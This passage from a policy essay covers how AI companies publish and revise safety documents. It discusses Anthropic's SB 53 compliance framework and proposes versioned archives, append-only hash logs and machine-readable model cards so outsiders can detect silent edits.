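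Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing this. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. The explanation came in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Gallagher calls the new framework significantly thinner and objects that it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. In her view, Anthropic is now bound only by a vague policy, because its detailed one is voluntary. She writes that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed the framework, because it was designed to be easy to pass.

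Anthropic has given several reasons for the split. When it published the framework, it wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy should reflect what it believes is best practice, even where that differs from or goes beyond the law. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic added that it wanted to focus on the most important measures rather than cover every legal obligation. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, whereas SB 53 sets specific thresholds.

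Those are good reasons to have two documents, but they don't explain why the binding one should contain fewer firm promises. The law creates an incentive for that, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, and each specific promise adds legal risk that a vague one mostly avoids. This doesn't prove that Anthropic acted for that reason. Frameworks with little detail may be harder to defend in New York, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires only a description of their approach.

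Gallagher acknowledges the case for leaving the content to companies, citing Dean Ball's argument that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. She proposes instead that independent experts write the standards under government oversight, as happens with accounting rules in the United States.

The split also affects which edits a company must disclose. The 30-day rule clearly covers Anthropic's compliance framework, but it may not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy. A regulator could argue that it does, since California defines a framework by a document's content, not its title. Anthropic could reply that the policy is voluntary and uses a different definition of risk.

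Anthropic still promises to publish changes to its voluntary policy by the day they take effect, which is stricter than the law's 30 days. It promises to keep the current version online but not earlier ones, though in practice it links to those too. It makes a stronger promise for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, whose past editions it says will stay available at the same address.

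Anthropic's page about voluntary commitments puts the policy and the compliance framework under one heading, so an assessor has to check which of the two contains a given promise. Saving the framework also took some effort at first, because Anthropic's portal displayed it as page images with no obvious way to copy or download the text, even though the browser was receiving an ordinary PDF.

### What different publishing practices let outsiders check

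Providers can do much more than the laws require, and most of the methods are cheap.

| Practice | What an outsider can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dated change notes | That the provider admits a change | The note leaves changes out, or the provider later edits it |
| Redlines | The marked insertions and deletions | The provider leaves some changes unmarked |
| A permanent address for each version | The full text of every version | The provider replaces the file at an old address |
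| Public Git history | Every recorded version and the exact differences | The provider rewrites the history |
| arXiv versions | Each version, with a date set by arXiv | The provider updates only its own website |
| A DOI for each version | Which version a citation refers to | The provider changes the file behind the DOI |
| Securities filings | The original and each amendment, with dates set by the regulator | The filing leaves out most test results |

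Change notes and redlines are convenient, but readers have to trust them unless they have both full versions. If Norvale published a redline from version 2 to version 3 of its safety policy and forgot to mark one deletion, only someone with a copy of version 2 could tell. A permanent address for each version lets any reader make that comparison, as long as Norvale doesn't alter or remove the files.

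Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, makes tampering easier to detect. Each saved version, called a commit, has an identifier computed from its content and the identifier of the commit before it. If Norvale secretly changed its March card, the identifiers of that commit and every later one would change. Anyone who had downloaded the earlier history would notice, but someone without a copy would not. The dates in a Git history are also weak evidence, because they come from the author's computer and the author can easily set them to any value.

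When a provider posts a document to arXiv, a public server for research papers, arXiv controls the stored copies. It labels successive versions v1, v2 and so on, and earlier versions normally stay available even if an author withdraws the paper. Providers can use arXiv for their own documents, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o system card in 2024.

A DOI is a permanent identifier that redirects readers to a document's current address. It doesn't protect the content by itself, since the owner can change the document at that address. Repositories such as Zenodo give each version its own DOI, plus another that covers all versions. If Zenodo removes a record, a page remains to show that it existed.

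Securities filings are kept under a stricter system. A company listed in the United States that finds a mistake in its annual report (Form 10-K) files an amendment (Form 10-K/A). The regulator's public database, EDGAR, records when it accepted each filing and keeps the original alongside the amendment, so a reader can see both without asking the company. However, the filings cover what investors need to know, so they rarely include details such as a model's refusal rate.

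### A public log that nobody can quietly edit

An append-only log accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which protects visitors to websites. A browser recognises a genuine site by its certificate, issued by an organisation called a certificate authority. In 2011, attackers broke into the authority DigiNotar and created false certificates, including one for Google. Engineers at Google then designed public logs where authorities record the certificates they issue, so that a website's owner can spot one that nobody requested.

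Providers could record their documents in the same way. Each entry would need:

- the provider's name and the document's title, version number and address
- the hash of the file
- the hash of the version it replaces
- a short reason for the change
- the provider's signature, and the time at which the log received the entry.

The log would store its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that OpenTimestamps uses to combine many hashes into one. To see how this exposes a missing entry, suppose the log has four entries at the end of March, and the second is Norvale's system card of 2 March. The log's operator combines their hashes in pairs until one value, R₄, remains, then signs and publishes it. The assessor saves R₄.

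In April, Norvale adds two more versions of its card. The log hashes these two entries and combines them into a value N, and the new overall value is

R₆ = H(R₄, N)

where H is the hash function. To prove that it only added entries, the operator sends the assessor N. The assessor combines N with the saved R₄ and checks that the result is R₆.

Suppose instead that the operator had removed or altered the March card to help Norvale. The first four entries would no longer produce R₄. The operator would need to find another N that still gave the published result, which is practically impossible with a secure hash function.

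This protects the list, but a provider can still edit its website without making an entry. In Certificate Transparency, the major browsers address this by rejecting certificates without proof of logging. Nothing similar would stop a reader from opening an unlogged system card, but a monitor could compare the live file's hash with the latest entry and raise an alarm if they differed. Publishers of safety ratings could also refuse to use unlogged documents.

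A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show each to different people. Readers can detect this by comparing the signed values they have received, or by relying on independent witnesses who countersign each value. If the log contains only hashes, someone also has to keep the documents, since nobody can reconstruct a lost system card from its hash. Logging a document also doesn't verify the figures in it, such as a reported refusal rate.

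### Cards that a program can read

Many of the problems with anchors and text comparison arise because providers publish test results in PDFs made for people. A machine-readable card gives each result labelled fields, for example:

```
{
  "model": "norvale-3-2026-02-10",
  "test": "single-message harmful requests",
  "requests": 1000,
  "refused": 980,
  "safety_filter": "on",
  "test_month": "2026-02",
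  "card_version": "1.0"
}
```

If Norvale changed 980 to 940, a program would report the changed field without searching for a sentence or inferring which column a number belonged to. An empty field would also be easier to notice than a missing sentence.

An Act of the Illinois General Assembly requires machine-readable summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This is useful, but the Act doesn't define the format, so a provider might argue that a PDF with searchable text is enough. The requirement also covers only the summaries, so Norvale could leave its ordinary benchmark results in an image. Providers that publish both a PDF and a data file should produce them from the same source, or the two may not match.

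Evaluation Cards is a public database of AI test results in a common format. It links each score to a source document and the organisation that reported it, and separates the developer's own results from those reported by others. Each model has a stable identifier, such as `ec/models/anthropic/claude-opus-4.7`. The database is dated and versioned, and its maintainers don't edit old versions. Its guide for journalists therefore recommends citing a score with the date of the database snapshot.

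If a provider changes a score, a reader can still look up the figure the database held on the earlier date. When the database's maintainers correct their own error, it also stays visible in the old version. But the database may miss a figure that is online for only a few hours, and a score without its surrounding text can't replace an archived copy of the system card.

The site also shows how well documented a record is. In the guide's example, 14 of 39 details are available, or 36%. This percentage is useful for finding weak claims quickly, but like the Transparency Atlas, it measures disclosure rather than accuracy.

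The guide sensibly warns that a blank means nobody reported a result, not that the model scored zero. Elsewhere it goes too far, calling an undisclosed detail "a claim deliberately not made" and telling journalists that a missing safety test "is your story". The provider may have published the information in a document that the database doesn't cover.

### Correcting errors and removing dangerous text

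Providers have good reasons to change documents quickly. A wrong score can mislead customers, and a system card may accidentally explain how to get around a safeguard. Requiring approval for every edit or banning all removals would leave such mistakes online for longer.

Neither is necessary. For an ordinary correction, the provider can publish the new version at once and leave the old one at its own address, labeled out of date. The change note should appear at the same time. The 30 days that the state laws allow may be reasonable for a new policy with a detailed justification, but would be far too long for test scores like Astra's.

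Providers also make many trivial edits, and a change note that listed them all would make the important ones hard to find. The log can record every new file automatically, while the note covers only changes in meaning. Readers who doubt the provider's selection can compare the full versions.

Dangerous text needs a different approach because the old version can't stay public. Suppose Norvale discovers that two sentences in its card describe a way around its safety filter. It can remove them immediately and publish this note:

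> **Version 1.2, 6 April 2026.** At 14:10 UTC we removed two sentences from Section 6 because they described a way around our safety filter. We made no other changes. A copy of version 1.1 with those sentences blacked out remains available, and our auditor has the full text.

Readers can compare the blacked-out copy with version 1.2 to confirm that Norvale changed nothing else. They have to trust the auditor about the two removed sentences, but they know when and why the sentences were removed. Git is poorly suited to this kind of removal because deleting text from an old commit changes the identifiers of all the later ones, which makes a necessary removal look like tampering. A log that contains only hashes avoids this problem because a document can be deleted without changing its log entry.

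Even a hash can reveal a secret if only a few possibilities exist. Suppose Norvale blacks out a three-digit number in a plain text file and leaves everything else public. Anyone could try every number from 000 to 999, hash each version of the file, and see which hash matches the one in the log. Norvale can prevent this by adding a long random value to the file before hashing it and keeping that value private. It can later give the auditor the full file and the random value to check against the log entry.

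Trade secret claims are harder for outsiders to assess, because a company can describe almost any embarrassing detail as commercially sensitive. The state laws require companies to explain each redaction but let them shorten the explanation where it would itself reveal too much. Anthropic gives itself more freedom in its voluntary risk reports, because its list of reasons for redactions is explicitly incomplete. But it promises that any outside reviewers will see a nearly unredacted version and comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

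Some company lawyers may still prefer vague change notes, since an opponent in court could quote a frank one. The good-faith exception in the state laws offers some protection. A developer that promptly corrected a reasonable mistake and disclosed the correction could probably show good faith more easily than one that replaced the figure without disclosing the change.
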